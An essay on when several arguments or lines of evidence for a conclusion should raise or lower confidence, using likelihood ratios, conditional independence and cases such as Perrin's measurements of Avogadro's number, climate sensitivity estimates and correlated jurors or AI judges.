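# When several independent arguments for a conclusion should raise or lower confidence

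## How arguments add up, and what it means for confidence to fall

People usually give more than one argument for an important conclusion. A prosecutor presents several kinds of evidence and a scientist several measurements, and their audience has to decide how much the number of arguments should count. Researchers in law and artificial intelligence study this problem as the accrual of arguments. Philosophers of religion speak of cumulative cases, and philosophers of science speak of consilience, the nineteenth-century scholar William Whewell's word for evidence from different classes of facts that supports one hypothesis. Agreement among arguments can be strong support for a conclusion, because it would be surprising for them all to favor it if it were false. But it can also be a sign that someone chose the conclusion first and then looked for arguments.

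*Convergent argumentation*, an entry on argument structure from the French national research organisation CNRS, gives three reasons a person might offer for buying a new computer: the old one is ageing, a favourite brand is discounted, and a bonus has just come in. Suppose the person adds that the old battery now lasts an hour and that a colleague likes the new model. If the person had no view last week and set out to learn whether the purchase made sense, five reasons in favour are fairly good support. If the person instead saw the computer in a shop window at noon, wanted it, and had all five reasons by dinner, most listeners would trust the same list less, and some would count its length against it. The CNRS entry observes that speakers who join reasons with "besides" present each one as sufficient by itself and the rest as extra. A suspicious listener may wonder why someone with one sufficient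 reason went on to find four others.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Probability theory gives a way to measure how far an argument ought to move anybody. The *prior odds* of a conclusion are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the argument comes in, so that a probability of 20% makes odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. (With an argument, the evidence is roughly that its premises hold up on inspection.) The *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. Write Bayes' theorem once for the conclusion and once for its negation, divide one equation by the other, and the overall probability of the evidence cancels. What remains is short:

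posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises confidence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. According to *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (2014), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1878 to call the logarithm of this ratio the "weight of evidence", and Alan Turing and I. J. Good, among others, later arrived at the same measure independently. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the weights of independent arguments can be added together.

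A conclusion that starts at odds of 1 to 4 has a probability of 20%. If three arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 3, and we can simply multiply the ratios, the odds rise to 3 to 4, then 9 to 4, then 27 to 4. The probability rises to 43%, then 69%, then 87%. The three arguments together make the conclusion likely, although no single one would have made it more likely than not.

Now suppose the second and third arguments are the first one reworded. Anyone who accepted the first would accept the other two whether or not the conclusion is true, so for that person their ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Nobody could tell the two situations apart by studying each argument separately.

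### Conditional independence

Plain multiplication requires *conditional independence*, which means that once one knows whether the conclusion is true, learning one piece of evidence does not change the probability of another. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (Johnson, 1985) gives the standard formula, in which the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the product of the separate ratios. The formula requires the evidence to be independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. If either condition fails, one can still multiply, but each new ratio has to take account of the evidence already in hand. The second ratio then compares how probable the second argument is *given the first* if the conclusion is true with how probable it is given the first if the conclusion is false. This version is always correct, but it is much harder to use because people rarely have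 any idea what those probabilities are.

The half about falsehood fails more easily. An example from the philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne shows why, although he uses it for another purpose. In *The Existence of God*, Swinburne (2004) lists three facts about one Smith, whom the police suspect of murdering Mrs Jones: Smith has blood on his hands, was near the scene at the time, and stood to gain from the death. No one of these facts makes his guilt probable, but together they may. If Smith is innocent, he might have been across town, in which case he would probably have no blood on his hands, or he might have found the body, which would put him at the scene and probably leave blood on his hands. So even if we assume he is innocent, the blood makes his presence at the scene a good deal more likely.

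To illustrate the size of the error, suppose Smith is initially equally likely to be the murderer, to have merely found the body, or to have been elsewhere. Suppose also that each of the two clues has a probability of 0.9 in either of the first two cases and 0.1 in the third, and that the clues are independent within each case. One clue raises the probability of guilt from 33% to 47%. Multiplying the two clues' separate likelihood ratios, which are 1.8 each, gives 62%, but the correct answer is just under 50%. Further clues of this kind can never raise it past 50%, because they count only against Smith's having been elsewhere. The motive is stronger evidence than it looks, because people who merely find a body do not usually profit from the death.

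Suppose three or more hypotheses are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and the pieces of evidence are independent both given each hypothesis and given its negation. Johnson proved that at most one piece of evidence can then change the probability of any given hypothesis, so the assumptions meant to justify combining arguments make it impossible to combine them. Johnson's remedy is to keep the assumption of independence given each definite hypothesis, which is often roughly true, and drop the assumption of independence given only that the hypothesis is false. In practice, this means weighing a conclusion against specific ways it could be wrong.

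Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that evidence resting on different materials, theories or assumptions is not necessarily independent in the probabilistic sense, so arguments of visibly different kinds can still fail the test.

### Convergent, linked and serial arguments

The multiplication rule concerns *convergent* arguments, each of which supports the conclusion by itself. The discount and the bonus, for example, each count in favor of the new computer. Premises are *linked* when they support the conclusion only in combination. As Swinburne points out, "All students have long hair" and "Smith is a student" together prove that Smith has long hair, though neither shows it alone. In a *serial* argument, the conclusion of one step is a premise of the next.

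Linked and serial arguments get weaker as they get longer, because every part has to hold. If each step is 90% probable given the ones before it, the probability that all the steps hold is 59% for five steps and 35% for ten. The conclusion is at least this probable, since it may also be true for some other reason. *Arguments and Defeat* illustrates this weakening with the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, and so does removing the next, but repeating the step enough times leads to the conclusion that a heap can contain no sand. *Arguments and Defeat* explains the puzzle by saying that each step weakens the argument a little, until it no longer justifies its conclusion.

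In a convergent case, by contrast, if one argument fails, the others keep whatever force they had, and an opponent has to answer each one separately. CNRS compares a demonstration to a chain and a convergent case to a net, which still catches fish when a mesh is broken, "at least the biggest ones".

Not everyone agrees that convergent arguments add up. In 1991 John Pollock, a philosopher who worked on defeasible reasoning (reasoning whose conclusions new information can overturn), found it natural to suppose that they do, but denied it. Verheij (1995), in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, held that they do and built a formal system in which groups of arguments can defeat other groups, so arguments that would each be defeated alone can survive together.

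### Ten leaky buckets

The best-known attack on adding arguments together comes from the philosophy of religion. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), the atheist philosopher Antony Flew criticized theologians who admit that a proof of God's existence fails but still keep it as a "pointer" or as part of an accumulation of evidence. He wrote that if one leaky bucket will not hold water, that is no reason to expect ten to do so. Alasdair MacIntyre had remarked in 1959 that "three fallacious arguments are no better than one".

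Anthony Quinton reviewed Flew's book in "Against Religion" (*The Spectator*, 1966) and agreed that ten invalid arguments are no better than one. His reason was that ten times zero is zero. But ten witnesses who are not wholly reliable are better than one, and Quinton thought Flew had hardly distinguished the two principles. A worthless argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so ten of them do leave the odds unchanged. The question is then whether an argument that fails as a proof must have a ratio of 1.

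Swinburne answers that it need not. He calls an argument a correct *C-inductive* argument if its premises raise the probability of the conclusion, and a correct *P-inductive* argument if they make the conclusion more probable than not. With prior odds of 1 to 4, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 is C-inductive but not P-inductive, while two such independent arguments together are both. Swinburne suggests that Flew and the early MacIntyre assumed that only deductive arguments are good. In *Natural Theology and the Uses of Argument* (2013), McGrew and Depoe also find a positive role for "weak" arguments within a cumulative case.

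How much could a failed proof be worth? Pruss (2015), in *Counting up arguments*, offers a toy model. Each argument is valid and has one controversial premise. The premises and the conclusion all start with a probability of one half and are independent of one another. To discover an argument is to learn that if its premise is true, so is the conclusion. With *m* arguments for the conclusion and *n* against, the probability of the conclusion comes out as 2^m / (2^m + 2^n), which is 80% for three against one and 99.6% for ten against two. In effect each argument in favour doubles the odds. If the conclusion is true, "if the premise, then the conclusion" holds automatically, and if it is false, the conditional holds only when the premise is false as well, which is half the time. (Ted Poston, whose question prompted the model, preferred to treat arguments as draws from an urn.)

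The same reasoning lets us calculate the strength of each argument in Flew's bucket analogy. A premise with a prior probability of *r* gives its argument a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is zero, the ratio is 1, and Flew is right that adding more such arguments doesn't help. If *r* is 10%, the ratio is only about 1.11, far from a proof, but ten such arguments multiply the odds by almost 2.9, enough to raise a conclusion's probability from 20% to 42%. This supports Swinburne's general point, but only if the ten premises are independent, which is the first thing to doubt in a real dispute.

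Flew's objection is still partly right. Prakken (2005), in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, states the principle that flawed reasons may not accrue, so one tests each reason first and combines only those that pass. Defenders of cumulative cases are sometimes unclear about this. Koffarnus (2026), writing in a church magazine, answers the objection by saying that leaky buckets can be lined up to cover each other's holes. The example starts with a design argument that supports only the existence of some designer, then uses a verse of scripture to identify that designer with the God of the Bible. But this is a serial argument, and its second step adds another way to be wrong.

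The philosopher Graham Oppy is wary of cumulative cases for a different reason. *Graham Oppy on the Cumulative Case for God*, an extract from his book *Arguing About Gods* (2006), begins with valid deductive arguments. If all of them have false or question-begging premises, joining them gives another defective argument. If even one is free of such defects, it is enough on its own, and adding the others only makes it longer. This is correct for someone who knows which premises are true, but a second argument can still help someone who doesn't. In Pruss's model, it raises the probability from 67% to 80%.

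Oppy's other point is harder to answer. He argues that once the arguments are probabilistic, the only interesting question is how probable the conclusion is given *all* the relevant evidence, not just a carefully selected part of it. In Pruss's formula, ten arguments for a conclusion give it a probability of 99.9% if there are none against it, but 50% if there are ten. Swinburne accepts that all the evidence must be considered, and postpones his verdict on theism until he has also weighed the argument from evil.

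### Three senses of lower confidence

The claim that additional arguments should lower confidence is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about it comes from running different comparisons together.

The mildest effect is a *discount*, where confidence ends up lower than plain multiplication would make it. The three reworded arguments are an extreme case. Hearing the second and third leaves confidence unchanged at 43%, while multiplication would have raised it to 87%.

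A *drop* means that confidence is lower than it was with fewer arguments. Prakken describes two witnesses who make the same statement and come from a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's false statements than their true ones. Suppose the first witness's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability of the conclusion from 20% to 43%. If the second witness would confirm a true statement 40% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, the second testimony has a likelihood ratio of one half given the first, and the probability falls to 27%. Stegenga and Menon show that additional scientific evidence can also lower confidence, even when the lines of evidence rest on different materials and theories.

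In a *reversal*, confidence falls below its level before any of the arguments. If the second witness confirms true statements only 20% of the time, and false ones 80% of the time as before, the probability ends at 16%, below the initial 20%. Prakken gives an everyday example from practical reasoning. Heat is a reason not to go jogging, and so is rain, but some joggers find the two together so pleasant that the combination is a reason to go.

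For two arguments that would each raise confidence alone, a reversal always involves a drop and a drop always involves a discount, but not the other way round. Each requires different evidence. A listener can discount the five reasons for the new computer just by noticing that an ageing machine and a failing battery are nearly the same complaint. For confidence to drop, so that five reasons convince the listener less than two did, the listener must think the extra three were more likely to be given if the purchase is a mistake than if it is a good idea. A reversal, where the purchase seems a worse idea than it did before anyone spoke, requires still more. The listener must think the whole list is more likely to come from a buyer who is wrong than from one who is right.

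## Why agreement between different methods can be strong evidence

Agreement between different methods is strong evidence for a conclusion when the methods would be unlikely to agree if it were false. For example, Jupiter's moons and the Earth's tides would be unlikely to support the same law of force if the law were wrong. Whewell had cases like this in mind when he wrote about consilience. A list of five reasons to buy a new computer is much weaker evidence that the purchase is wise, because anyone who wants a computer could come up with five reasons even if it weren't.

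### Whewell and the surprising fit

Whewell's favorite example was Newton's law of gravitation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* sets out the steps. From the motions of Jupiter's moons, Newton inferred a force that pulls them toward Jupiter and weakens with the square of the distance. From the motions of the planets, he separately inferred a force of the same form toward the Sun. He saw that these results pointed to one kind of cause, brought in falling bodies as well, and arrived at a law for all matter. He then extended the law to the tides without needing to add anything new.

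Castellani (2024), in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, stresses the importance Whewell gave to surprise. The inverse-square law that explained Kepler's third law of planetary motion turned out to explain the first two as well, and then the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the direction of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated to orbits. Whewell thought this gave the theory "a stamp of truth beyond the power of ingenuity to counterfeit".

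Likelihood ratios explain the remark. A theorist can shape a hypothesis to fit the facts already known, so a good fit with those facts is quite probable even if the hypothesis is false. Theorists can't do that for facts they have not yet considered, though they can still patch the hypothesis afterwards, as Whewell knew. Chemists who believed that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston could explain much about combustion, but to get the weights right they had to suppose that phlogiston has negative weight. If theorists may add an assumption like that whenever a new kind of fact turns up, the theory will fit whatever happens, and the fit is almost no evidence that the theory is true. Coko finds the same "no-coincidence" reasoning in other nineteenth-century writers, including John Herschel.

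Castellani also applies consilience to a case without any observations. Around 1970 physicists were trying to describe particles that feel the strong nuclear force with an early form of string theory. In 1971 Claud Lovelace found that one calculation worked only if space and time together had 26 dimensions, and he presented the result as a joke. Other physicists then proved that a version of the theory was free of negative probabilities as long as it had no more than 26 dimensions. In 1973, when physicists were already taking the number seriously, a group that started from the string itself got 26 again. But all three calculations belonged to one theoretical program, and the theory failed as an account of the strong force, although physicists later revived it as a theory of all the forces. The agreement was good evidence that the theory required 26 dimensions, but much weaker evidence about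 how many dimensions there are.

### Thirteen routes to Avogadro's number

Agreement between measurements can be stronger evidence, and the standard example is the case for atoms, which some scientists still doubted at the start of the twentieth century. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of any substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, Perrin (1926) recalled that physicists had estimated it from the viscosity of gases and got values from 40 to 120 × 10²². He admired this work but thought it could not convince anyone, because the theory behind it rested on doubtful simplifications, such as perfectly round molecules. He thought people would be convinced if "entirely different paths" led to the same values.

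One of Perrin's own methods used tiny balls of resin, all the same size, suspended in water. Air gets thinner with height, and a gas with heavier molecules thins faster. Oxygen at 0 °C halves in density every 5 kilometers. In one of Perrin's suspensions, the number of grains likewise halved every 6 thousandths of a millimeter, so each grain, after allowing for buoyancy, must weigh roughly 800 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Weighing a grain therefore gives the weight of the molecule, and from that Avogadro's number. Perrin got 68 × 10²². Changing the resin, the liquid, the temperature and the mass of the grains made no real difference to the result.

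Perrin also measured how far grains wander as they jiggle in a liquid, and how fast they turn. Nobody had known even roughly how fast they turned, but his measurements of the turning gave a value of 65 × 10²² for Avogadro's number. Other physicists got similar values from the blueness of the sky, the radiation of hot bodies, the electric charge on specks of dust and the helium that radioactive substances give off. In 1913 Perrin put thirteen determinations in one table, ranging from 60 to 75 × 10²², and concluded that the existence of molecules now had "a probability bordering on certainty".

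If there were no molecules to count, each procedure might have produced an unrelated number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 120. The chance that *n* such numbers all land within a span covering a fraction *r* of that range is *n*·*r*^(*n*−1) − (*n*−1)·*r*^*n*. Perrin's values cover 15 units out of 80. Three unrelated numbers would land that close together about 9% of the time, and thirteen would do so about once in 50 million. If molecules exist and the methods are decent, we would expect such a match. The likelihood ratio is therefore very large, provided that chance is the only alternative and nobody adjusted a result toward the others.

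The table is less impressive as a measurement of the number itself, because its thirteen values average 66, about 10% above today's figure of 60.2, and none is below 60. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* (1926) gave the results of Perrin's three main methods as 68.2, 68.8 and 65. The first two agree to within 1%, but Perrin explained in his lecture that the bottom of the vessel had slowed his wandering grains because they were too close to it. Measurements farther from the walls gave 64.

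Philosophers disagree about what kind of inference this is. According to Castellani, Wesley Salmon regarded it as an argument to a common cause and thought the agreement would be miraculous if matter were not made of molecules. Nancy Cartwright sees it as an inference to the most probable cause, and denies that the agreement also supports the explanatory laws physicists use in making it.

Bas van Fraassen, who doubts that science gives us reason to believe in things we cannot observe, thinks Perrin's results do not show that molecules exist. In his view, Perrin showed that measurement can fix the quantities in the molecular theory, which gives the theory a proper empirical basis. Perrin himself gave this view some support by noting that eliminating Avogadro's number from the thirteen equations leaves twelve that connect only observable things, such as the light of a furnace and the spread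 of grains in water. Someone could accept all twelve without taking a position on whether molecules exist.

Alan Chalmers replies by asking how the theory could get so much right without being at least roughly true. That does not quite meet the objection, because the hypothesis that everything observable happens *as if* there were molecules predicts the same agreement. The agreement therefore cannot favor either hypothesis, though it does count against any view on which the sky and the resin are unrelated. The philosopher Richard Dawid comes closer to the difficulty. He holds that Perrin's results make a convincing case for atoms only if coincidence is the only known alternative explanation and there is unlikely to be another that nobody has thought of. Agreement among measurements cannot establish either condition.

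### When models agree

In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins applied this way of thinking to mathematical models. Any manageable model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so a biologist needs a way to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify differently. If they lead to the same result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. This method is called *robustness analysis*. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* illustrates it with the Volterra principle. In many models where a predator and its prey keep each other in check, a poison that kills both leaves more prey and fewer predators.

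Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models cannot be independent, since Levins requires them to share an assumption, so if one gives the result, the others become more likely to give it too. Orzack and Sober also asked why agreement between models should be evidence of truth when everyone knows the models are false.

William Wimsatt had suggested a better place to look for independence in 1981. The results of the methods need not be independent, he thought, but their failures should be. If each of *n* methods has a probability *p* of leading us astray, and they go wrong independently, the probability that all of them do is *p*^*n*. With four methods that each fail 30% of the time, that is less than 1%. (This is the probability of the agreement if the conclusion is false, not the probability that the conclusion is false.)

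Wimsatt knew that the condition can fail without anyone noticing. His example was group selection, the idea that natural selection can favor traits because they help whole groups survive. A series of mathematical models all implied that group selection hardly matters in evolution, and this looked like a robust finding. The biologist Michael Wade then showed that the models, despite their many differences, reached this result because they shared simplifying assumptions unfavorable to group selection.

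Even without a hidden bias of this sort, a result that follows from many models is still a result about models. Lehtinen rightly claims only that agreement between models, when it provides empirical support, does so by strengthening indirect links, and that it need not make the shared result highly probable.

### A method is different if it rules something out

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong requirement for both models and experiments. The jiggling that Perrin measured is called Brownian motion after the botanist Robert Brown, who saw it in 1827 in pollen from the plant *Clarkia pulchella*. Brown suspected that the grains' unusual size and shape caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. Perhaps the cause was something particular to pollen, such as a sexual drive, or a vital force in living matter. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment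 of the Sphinx, and they also moved.

These experiments were far from independent. They used much the same equipment and the same water, so whatever spoiled one would probably have spoiled the next. Yet stone from the Sphinx was an excellent choice of sample, because a vital force could not explain why stone moves. In Schupbach's account, a new method is different in the sense that matters when it can distinguish the favored hypothesis from a rival. Suppose scientists have already found a result in several ways. Their favored hypothesis explains the findings, but so does a rival, and anyone who accepts the rival doesn't need the favored hypothesis to explain them. The scientists then look for a test where the favored hypothesis strongly predicts the same result and the rival strongly predicts that it will not appear. If it does appear, that rules out the rival and supports the favored hypothesis.

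To use invented numbers for Brown's case, suppose that after he has tested many kinds of pollen, the probability that invisible movements in the water cause the motion is 20%, that a vital force does is 50%, and that something else does is 30%. All three explanations predict that the next pollen will move too, so testing even a hundred more kinds would not change these probabilities. Now suppose that powdered stone is nearly certain to move if the water is responsible, nearly certain not to if a vital force is, and 50% likely to if the cause is something else. When the stone moves, the probability that the water is responsible rises from 20% to 57%. The stone experiment would have done very little for someone who had never taken vital forces seriously.

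Schupbach proves that when the rivals exclude each other, a successful test of this kind always raises the probability of the favored hypothesis, and raises it more if the eliminated rival was a strong one. He describes the hypothesis as absorbing the support its eliminated rival had. This slightly overstates the gain, because "something else" gets a share too. If powdered stone was also certain to move under "something else", the water hypothesis rises only to 40%, while "something else" rises from 30% to 60%. Eliminating known rivals can make us more confident that the right explanation is one nobody has proposed, which is another form of Dawid's worry about Perrin.

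Rival hypotheses can both be true. Water and a vital force might both move the grains, in which case a test that rules out the vital force also rules out some of the ways the water hypothesis could be true. Schupbach argues that the water hypothesis will still typically become more probable, because the evidence no longer supports another explanation. But this depends on the probabilities, and he does not claim that it always happens.

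The approach also explains failures. Early electron micrographs showed a baglike structure in bacteria, the mesosome. It did not always appear when biologists prepared their samples in other ways, and they concluded that the preparation had produced it. The approach has something in common with Johnson's advice to weigh a conclusion against specific ways of being wrong, and it gives a practical answer to Orzack and Sober. Models can share any number of other assumptions, provided that each new model drops one that could still be responsible for the result. Observation is needed to determine whether an assumption shared by all the models is true.

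### Hudson's case against convergence

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, denies that reaching the same result by different methods has any advantage. He divides the arguments for such an advantage into two kinds. *Conditional independence* arguments assume that the methods' results are independent if the claim is true. *Intersection of independent lies* arguments follow Levins and support whatever the methods have in common.

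Hudson objects that conditional independence is too easy to satisfy. If a claim is true and a minimally reliable experiment testing it is repeated the next day, the first result has no bearing on the second, so the second run should add support, and so should a third. Scientists could then raise a claim to the highest probability it can reach by repeating the same experiment with trivial changes, and no scientist believes that.

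The problem is that Hudson leaves out half of the condition here, independence if the claim is *false*. Suppose a thermometer that reads two degrees too high makes a healthy child seem to have a fever. If the child is well, the first high reading makes a second one almost certain. Repeating the measurement rules out a one-off mistake but little else. Hudson recognizes that shared causes create this dependence, and considers a proposal by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann to hold such causes fixed as well. He objects that we then cannot simply assume that the methods do better than chance. This is a fair objection, but it is a reason to investigate the shared causes rather than to give up on different methods.

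Hudson's main example against Levins's kind of argument is a series of imaginary interviews in the sixteenth century. One person believes that the Sun goes around the Earth because the Church teaches it, another because Copernicus's arguments seem weak, and a third after reading Ptolemy. They hold the same false belief for different reasons. Hudson anticipates the reply that the Church's influence explains all three beliefs, and answers that one could just as well dismiss three people today who accept the modern view, since they too live in a culture that takes it for granted.

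But nobody should infer how the planets move from the number of people who held each view in either century. The sky looks much the same from the ground whether the Sun or the Earth moves, so people could easily have agreed on the wrong answer, and their agreement had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Galileo's telescope showed phases of Venus that were hard to explain under the old system. Hudson himself cites this observation as an example of what he would use instead of convergence.

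Hudson's best example adapts one of Salmon's. Ten witnesses report the same six characters on a taxi's license plate. A single random guess would be right about once in two billion tries, so the witnesses were clearly not guessing, and Salmon concludes that the plate bore those characters. Hudson then supposes that the driver has a trick plate that can display false characters. All ten witnesses read the display correctly but are wrong about the plate. An eleventh witness would not help, but a mechanic who took the plate apart would, and the registration records might. Schupbach's account recommends seeking this different kind of evidence.

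Hudson prefers *coherence* arguments, in which different methods establish different properties of a thing. One method shows that an object tastes sweet, another that it is white inside, and a third that it is crunchy, and we conclude that it is an apple. This is good advice, but it seems to be an indirect form of convergence. Each property makes it more probable that the object is an apple, and the three together do so because few other things have all of them. This reasoning resembles Whewell's. Hudson also asks why anyone would use a less reliable method to establish what a more reliable one has already shown. One possible reason is that the less reliable method may be able to rule out a mistake that the better one would make every time.

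### How sensitive is the climate?

Perrin's methods gave fairly precise numbers, but climate scientists have had to combine much vaguer evidence about *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 1979 a US panel put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave that as the likely range. Climate scientists often drew confidence from agreement between climate models. Schupbach cites a survey of six leading journals that found 118 articles relying on such agreement. But climate models have a good deal in common, as Wade's did.

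Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, used three bodies of evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. They worked out how probable each body of evidence would be at different climate sensitivities and combined the results. In their main calculation, sensitivity had a 66% chance of being between 2.6 and 3.9 °C and a 90% chance of being between 2.3 and 4.7 °C.

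If climate sensitivity were very low, each line of evidence would have to be wrong for a different reason. Clouds would have to dampen warming more than the physics suggests, air pollution would have to have hidden less of the recent warming than scientists think, and the last ice age would have to have been milder than its traces indicate. These errors are largely separate, and all of them would have to point the same way. But the lines of evidence do overlap. For example, they all depend on the heating effect of extra carbon dioxide, and scientists use climate models both to interpret the historical record and to study clouds.

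Sherwood and colleagues examined such links and judged the lines of evidence largely independent. When they repeated the calculation with different starting assumptions and with parts of the evidence left out, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C and the 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7 °C. Leaving out a line shows how well the result would hold up if that line only repeated the others, but it cannot reveal an error that they all share.

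In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. Nicholas Lewis disagreed. In *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022), he reworked the 2020 assessment with different statistical methods and revised inputs, and got a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C, which barely overlaps with the original. So the same three lines of evidence can seem to agree on quite different values, depending on many judgments about the inputs. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024), Cooper and colleagues revised only the evidence from the last ice age. They accounted for how ice sheets changed the pattern of ocean temperatures, which makes that period a less direct guide to warming today. Combined with the other evidence, this gave a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5 °C.

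## How overlap between arguments reduces their joint weight

All three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity rely on the same estimate of the heating effect of extra carbon dioxide, so an error in that estimate would affect all three. Most sets of arguments overlap in a similar way, and the overlap limits how much each further argument can add to confidence in the conclusion.

Sometimes the overlap is a premise that several arguments need. Suppose two valid arguments for a conclusion both use a premise P, which has a probability of 0.6, and each also needs a premise of its own with a probability of 0.8. The three premises are independent. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true, so each argument has a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance of being sound. At least one of them is sound if P is true and the other two premises are not both false:

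0.6 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.576

If the second argument replaced P with an equally probable premise independent of P, the figure would be 1 − 0.52², or about 0.73. Sharing P therefore cuts what the second argument adds from 25 percentage points to about 10.

A third argument through P brings the probability to 0.595, and a hundredth cannot bring it above 0.6, because all of them fail together if P is false. Ten arguments with nothing in common would reach 0.999. (These are probabilities that at least one argument is sound, so the conclusion itself may be more probable.)

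To strengthen such a case, it is better to look for evidence of P itself than to collect more arguments that use P. Evidence for P with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises P's probability from 0.6 to 0.82. The original two arguments then give the conclusion a probability of 0.79, which no number of additional arguments through P could have reached. If P's probability had been 0.99 from the start, sharing P would have lowered the conclusion's probability only from 0.957 to 0.950. Stegenga and Menon make the same point about instruments. Two kinds of microscope may both rely on wave optics, but physicists have confirmed wave optics so well that the shared reliance is no reason to distrust the microscopes' agreement.

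Their main historical example has a much less certain shared premise. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty studied a substance that turns harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones, and argued from six lines of evidence that it was DNA. The substance had roughly the chemical composition of DNA, absorbed ultraviolet light like DNA, moved like DNA in an electric field, and had a suitable molecular weight. Enzymes that break down protein and RNA did not affect it, but an enzyme that breaks down DNA stopped it from working.

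Avery's six tests all used material from the same purification process. Most biologists expected genes to consist of protein, and critics pointed out that the chemical tests of the time could miss a protein content of up to 5%. If the active substance was a trace of protein, the results could have looked much the same. Avery's hypothesis that it was DNA turned out to be right, but the critics had found a real weakness in the evidence, which a seventh test on the same material would not have fixed.

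### The effective number of sources

Sources often overlap only in part. For example, two economists may have read many of the same papers but not all of them. One way to measure how much this overlap reduces their joint weight is the *effective number*, which is how many independent sources would carry as much information as the overlapping ones.

Suppose *k* people estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 1 if the errors always match and 0 if they show no tendency to go together. The variance of the average of the *k* estimates is then one person's variance times (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*. Averaging *n* independent estimates would simply divide the variance by *n*. Setting the two equal gives:

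effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

When estimates are averaged, ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as only 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent people. Adding ten more people raises this to only 4.2, and as the group grows the number approaches a ceiling of 1/*ρ*, which is 5 here. With a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling is 2. There is a ceiling because averaging cancels the errors people make separately but leaves the part they all share.

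Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that a group of dependent experts is equivalent to a smaller or equal number of independent ones, although sometimes one can only put bounds on that number. Researchers have since applied the formula to AI models that grade other models' work, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

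The formula describes averages. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it applies directly to raw errors only if they all have the same variance. An expert who is much more accurate than the rest can be worth more than the formula's value for the whole group.

Correlation between two sources reduces their joint weight only when it is between their *errors*, or between their answers once the truth is held fixed. Two good thermometers in a hospital ward agree about which patients have a fever because both of them work. Someone who calculated the correlation of their readings across all the patients would wrongly conclude that the second thermometer is nearly useless. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an example of this problem. Two AI models' judgments seemed far more correlated than those of the other models,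 but the difference disappeared when the calculation treated correct and incorrect items separately.

A third problem is that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a majority is right, a point that *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) traces to work by Ladha in the early 1990s. Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time, with no correlation between any two of them. The formula gives an effective number of 3, and if they are fully independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. But with the same pairwise figures, the majority can also be right 84% of the time, if all three people are wrong whenever the majority is wrong. If instead exactly one person is right whenever the majority is wrong, the majority is right only 52% of the time, which is less often than any single member.

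### Juries that hear the same evidence

The classic result about majorities is the *Condorcet jury theorem*. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and everyone votes for exactly one. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

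Real juries seem unlikely to approach certainty just by adding jurors, because the jurors share evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors doesn't make it less misleading.

Condorcet's theorem requires the votes to be independent once we know whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose we know the defendant is guilty, but the first ten jurors vote to acquit. We would suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too, so the votes are not independent in this sense. Dietrich and List instead assume that the votes are independent given the evidence. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would, but even an ideal observer has only the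 evidence heard in court.

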